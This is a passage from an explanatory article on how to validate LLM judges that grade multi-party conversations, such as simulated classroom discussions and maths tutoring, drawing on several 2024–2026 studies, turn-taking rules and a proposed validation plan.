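The study also gives little reason to expect the same gain in multi-party grading. Many of MagicSchool's judges read a single reply and ignore the user's messages and all earlier turns. The repairs didn't work well enough for five other judges, which checked whether a reply followed every instruction that applied in a conversation. Even the best versions of these five flagged between 2% and 21% of the test replies, so the team left them out of the final 21 judges. Rohlfs and colleagues blame the long and varied sets of instructions these judges have to read, and a lesson with several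 speakers could cause similar trouble.

### Repeated runs and shared errors

Requiring a unanimous verdict works well against random errors. Before the repair, MagicSchool's judges flagged 7.7% of replies on average. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a sound reply 7.7% of the time, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that three runs all flag the same sound reply is

$$0.077^3 \approx 0.0005$$

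or about 0.05%.

MagicSchool's runs were far from independent. For three of the judges, the team first went from one run to three with the same rubric, which cut flags by only about 40% on average. These judges flagged less than 3% of replies in a single run, and at that rate three independent runs would have removed over 99.9% of the flags. Most of the flags therefore had a cause that was present in every run. A few may have been real failures, but the audit found very few.

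The old rubric for excessive praise failed any reply with three or more phrases of praise close together, so it wrongly failed replies that praised specific points in a student's work and then corrected the rest. Running the judge again doesn't prevent these false alarms, because the phrases are still there to count. The new rubric fails a reply only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a first reading and crowds out the teaching.

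Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics helped more than the repeated runs, though they didn't measure the effects separately. Five of the judges still run only once, so repetition can't have helped them. One of these, which checks whether the language suits the student's grade, went from flagging 11.28% of replies to flagging none.

Repeating the judgment would do just as little to reduce style bias. The judges in the group-chat study agreed with one another far more than with people, so a panel of them would mostly have confirmed their shared preference for GPT-5.1. Lagonsin reports that Google recommends comparing at least two models and giving each criterion its own judge, so that good writing doesn't raise the score for an unrelated criterion. Even then, the models could agree because they share an error.

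A unanimous rule also misses more real failures. If a judge recognises a fault in 90% of runs, three independent runs will all flag it only 73% of the time, and five will do so 59% of the time. MagicSchool accepts the extra misses because its judges don't protect students directly, and it keeps a record of split verdicts. Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using the rule for live moderation. The rule takes little computation, since the judge stops at the first pass and most replies pass on the first run.

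Requiring unanimity to fail a discussion, or softening the rubric, would make a lenient judge pass even more weak discussions. GPT-4o, for example, already scored classroom discussions higher than teachers did. Comparing each discussion with reference discussions lowered GPT-4o's scores, but by too much in maths. A developer may also need a different model, since none of the four new prompts in *RankJudge* brought Claude Opus 4.7 up to the level of better judges.

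### Labels that show who is talking to whom

A judge that loses track of a group conversation might do better with a more detailed transcript. In one task from *MP-Bench*, the test of voice agents in group discussions, three simulated people argue about a question, such as which continent has the most countries, and ask the agent who is right. GPT-5 judges the agent's answer with a transcript that gives the speaker, words and addressee of every earlier turn, and lists what the pronouns and similar phrases refer to.

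The judge has to check whether the person the agent sides with made the claim the agent supports. For example, "It's Africa, so Mia is correct" fails because Mia had chosen Europe. The kappa of 0.646 mentioned earlier comes from people's verdicts on 280 of these answers. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same verdict as GPT-5 on 89 to 92% of a larger sample. But *MP-Bench* doesn't compare this judge with one that lacks the extra labels, so it can't show how much the labels help.

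Speaker labels can help a model that is taking part in a conversation. In a game in which each player may respond only to certain others, Gemini 3.1 Pro read a transcript and decided whether it was its turn to speak. It was right 49% of the time without speaker labels, which is about chance, and 98% of the time with labels as plain as "Speaker 1". The test used only dialogues in which a model could identify the speakers with such labels but not without them, so a large gap was partly built in, and the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary conversation.

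Transcripts of simulated classes already name the speakers, so the main addition would be a label for whom each line addresses. These labels are easy to get in *MP-Bench* because the model that wrote the dialogues also supplied them. For a real class, people would have to add them by hand or rely on a model, and GPT-4o was poor at identifying addressees in the Japanese study. A simulator could store the addressee whenever it generates a student's line, but it would still have to infer whom a human teacher is talking to.

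*MultiTalk* (2026) tries to prevent a different error, crediting one person with what another said. It puts a speech model in place of one participant in a recorded meeting, and a judge, Gemma 4 31B, grades that participant. The judge first decides which of four roles the participant plays, such as facilitator, who runs the meeting, or evaluator, who raises risks and objections. The judge then uses five more prompts to score qualities such as keeping track of who said what. Each prompt tells the judge to use only that participant's lines as evidence.

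The judge's scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.90 with human scores on 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech models. These correlations are high, but all five models performed poorly, with average scores of 2.5 to 13.2 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for the real participants. The judge may have needed only to distinguish speech that was sometimes relevant from speech that almost never was. *MultiTalk* also reports no comparison with a judge that lacks the evidence rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

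The rule would be too narrow for grading a teacher. If the teacher asks Ana how she got five and Ana then finds her own mistake, Ana's line is the best evidence that the question worked. A classroom judge should be able to cite that line as an effect of the teacher's question without crediting the teacher with Ana's idea.

### Measures that need no judge

A program can count some things that a judge would otherwise have to estimate, but a crude count can mislead. *MultiTalk* measures participation as the share of the meeting between a speaker's first and last words, and compares the model's share with the real participant's. A model that says something useless at the beginning and the end can therefore score very well. PersonaPlex scored 98 out of 100 for participation but had the lowest overall score of the five models.

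*MPCEVAL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller set of measures. (This is a different group from the teams behind SimClass and Who&When.) It separately assesses who speaks, what they say, and whether the words fit that speaker. For a single turn, one measure checks whether the recent conversation mentions the next speaker by name. Others track how recently and how often that person has spoken, and how much of the wording is new.

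For a whole conversation, they measure how evenly people take part with normalised entropy:

$$E = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}$$

Here $p_i$ is speaker $i$'s share of the turns and $n$ is the number of speakers. The result is 1 if everyone speaks equally often and close to 0 if one person has nearly all the turns. In the popcorn round described earlier, the teacher and Leo each speak twice, and Maya, Sam and Priya once each, which gives 0.96. Polished wording can't raise this number, but reordering the turns wouldn't change it either, so it can't show whether the class followed the popcorn rule.

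The name measure is also unreliable for popcorn. Leo says "like Sam said" and then picks Priya, so he has mentioned both students, and either would count as an acceptable next speaker.

Zhang and colleagues measure content by calculating how far the meaning moves from the first utterance to the last, and how steadily. On one set of problem-solving discussions, conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek moved about equally far (1.28 and 1.27), but Claude's moved more steadily (0.97 compared with 0.81), a difference that a single overall score could hide.

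A higher score isn't always better. On the measure of how closely speakers stick to their usual themes, real people scored about 0.53 and the models 0.86 to 0.95. People probably score lower because they react to others and change the subject. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a profile instead of a total, and don't assume equal participation is always best. A developer who uses these measures for lessons still has to ask teachers which scores are desirable.

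### Conversations with known answers

Developers can also test a judge on conversations with deliberate mistakes, as *RankJudge* did. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) used this method for maths tutoring in *SIT-Eval*. They wrote 12 rules for tutors, such as not solving the problem for the student and asking for clarification when an answer is ambiguous.

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 500 dialogues. At each turn, the simulated student does one of nine things, such as getting distracted or making a mistake, and the tutor either follows the relevant rule or breaks it. The researchers chose whether the tutor would follow the rule, so they knew the right verdict. Three experts checked 100 of the dialogues and found problems with under 1% of the items.

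The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 2,655 of 3,145 decisions, or 84.4%. It was right every time on one of the rules about emotional support and 99% of the time on handling distraction, but only 77% of the time on whether the tutor revealed too much and 72% on whether the tutor adapted the explanation to the student. It wrongly failed tutors more than twice as often as it wrongly passed them. With results like these, a developer could let the judge check how tutors handle distraction and have people check the explanations.

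The same model wrote and judged the dialogues, so the 84.4% figure may be too high, as the results for Opus 4.7 in *RankJudge* suggest. Mussabayev and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the two best tutors from their main experiment, and Claude still scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (84% to 79%). This suggests that self-preference didn't determine the ranking, but it doesn't test the judge's accuracy on dialogues by another author.

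Deliberate mistakes may also be more obvious than natural ones. A developer who uses the results to correct a judge's error rates has to assume that the judge does equally well on real conversations. These dialogues have only one student, but known-answer tests should still be possible for some group conversations, including popcorn, where the rule determines who speaks next.

### Turn-taking rules in ordinary code

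A simulator doesn't need a language model to choose every speaker. Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, built the turn-taking rules of Sacks and colleagues into a murder-mystery game. Four agents play old friends on an island where someone has killed one of their group. Each agent knows different facts and has its own goals.

Before every turn, each agent decides whether to speak or listen and rates the importance of what it has in mind from 0 to 9. After every turn, GPT-4o checks whether the speaker has addressed a question or request to a particular person. If so, that person must respond next. Otherwise, the agent with the highest rating speaks.

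Nonomura and Mori compared these rules with two simpler systems. In one, the agents spoke in a new random order each round. In the other, the agent with the highest rating always spoke, even if someone had just asked another agent a question. In a sample conversation from that system, a character called Kozue asks five questions in a row without waiting for an answer.

Each system produced 50 conversations of ten turns. Most conversations had about one disruptive utterance with the full rules, such as one that ignored a question, and from one to eight with the simpler systems. Human scores centred on about 8 points with the full rules and about 4 with the simpler systems.

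The human scores measure how much the characters reveal and how close they get to solving the case, so they don't directly measure natural turn-taking. GPT-4 counted the disruptions, so that result depends on an LLM judge. GPT-4's coherence ratings didn't differ significantly between the full rules and the random order. Still, the gains are large, and they fit the sample conversations, where characters who are asked questions now answer them.

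The popcorn example needs a similar repair. The simulator should store whose turn it is, who may choose the next speaker, and how many lines of the program are left to explain. If the student who may choose the next speaker names someone, the simulator should use that name instead of the model's guess.

| What happens | Who has the turn next | Who may choose after that | Lines left |
|---|---|---|---|
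| The teacher announces popcorn and names Maya | Maya | Maya | 3 |
| Maya explains the first line and picks Leo | Leo | Leo | 2 |
| Leo hesitates | Leo | Leo | 2 |
| Sam interrupts | Leo | Leo | 2 |
| The teacher says that Leo still has the turn | Leo | Leo | 2 |
| Leo explains the second line, mentions Sam and picks Priya | Priya | The teacher | 1 |
| Priya explains the third line | The teacher | The teacher | 0 |

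The simulator uses the model to pick the most likely speaker only when nobody has the turn, for example after the teacher asks the whole class a question. While Leo has the turn, Sam can't get it just by having an eager persona. A developer who wants realistic interruptions can let Sam speak without changing the stored values.

The program still has to identify whom Leo picked. The model that writes his line could return the name separately, so that the program doesn't confuse Priya with Sam. A human teacher speaks freely, so a model would have to interpret her words. She must also be able to overrule the students by saying, "Actually, let's hear from Sam." The check also has to run after every student's turn, since students choose the next speaker.

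This repair gives up some flexibility, because each convention needs its own rules. It could help the judge as well as the selector, since the simulator could note in the transcript that Maya, not the teacher, chose Leo. The proposal appears to have no published test in a simulated classroom.

### A validation plan for a simulated classroom

Suppose a developer wants a judge to grade how well teachers lead discussions in a simulator. The plan below combines methods from published studies with some that are still proposals.

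| Test | What a good judge should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Agree with teachers about as well as they agree with one another | Published for classroom discussions |
| Shuffled copies | Prefer the original | Published for prose and other dialogue, a proposal for classrooms |
| Swapped speaker names | Keep the teacher's score and update answers about the students | Proposal |
| Style-matched pairs | Give the same teaching the same score | Published for summaries of equal length, a proposal for classrooms |
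| Results by convention | Do about equally well on each | Proposal |

The developer could collect 400 transcripts, 100 each from teacher-led lessons, open discussions, popcorn and think-pair-share. The transcripts should come from many teachers, and at least two models should play the students. Three experienced teachers would independently rate every transcript. They would answer a narrow question, such as whether the teacher responded to each wrong answer, and a broad one, such as how well the teacher built on students' ideas. If each teacher spent ten minutes per transcript, the ratings would take 200 hours in total.

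A smaller sample would be cheaper but much less informative. If the judge agrees with the teachers on 80% of 100 transcripts, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. With 25 transcripts, that range would widen to between 61% and 91%. The developer should use other transcripts to write the rubric and choose the judge model, to avoid the problem MagicSchool had when it tuned and tested its judges on the same replies.

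In the shuffle test, the judge compares each transcript with a shuffled copy, once with the original first and once with the copy first. A harder version moves only one answer ahead of its question. If the judge fails, the developer can add turn order to the rubric and rerun the test. In think-pair-share, the test should shuffle only the whole-class discussion, because any single order for the pair work is partly arbitrary.

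The name test can use the short programming class from the beginning, in which Ana says that the loop prints "one to five" and Ben corrects her. The developer swaps their names throughout. The teacher's score should stay the same, because her teaching hasn't changed. But if the judge has to identify the student whose mistake she never returned to, the answer must change from Ana to Ben. If the answer is still "Ana", the judge isn't using the speaker labels.

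To test a judge for style bias, someone rewrites the teacher's lines in the polished style of an AI assistant, keeping their length and every question, correction and invitation to speak. A teacher checks that the teaching is the same in both versions, and the judge should score them equally. In some other pairs, the polished version leaves out something useful, such as returning to Ana's mistake. The judge should prefer the plain version in those pairs. If it doesn't, the polished wording is making up for worse teaching in its scores.

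The developer should report all of these results separately for each convention. A judge that is right 93% of the time on three conventions and 61% of the time on popcorn averages 85%, and a reader who sees only the average won't know that the judge does poorly on popcorn. The developer should first test the speaker selector on its own, because when the selector picks the wrong student, a judge may count this as the teacher's error.

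The developer should also keep the transcripts and repeat the tests whenever the judge model changes. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model, even though the products were no less accurate than before.
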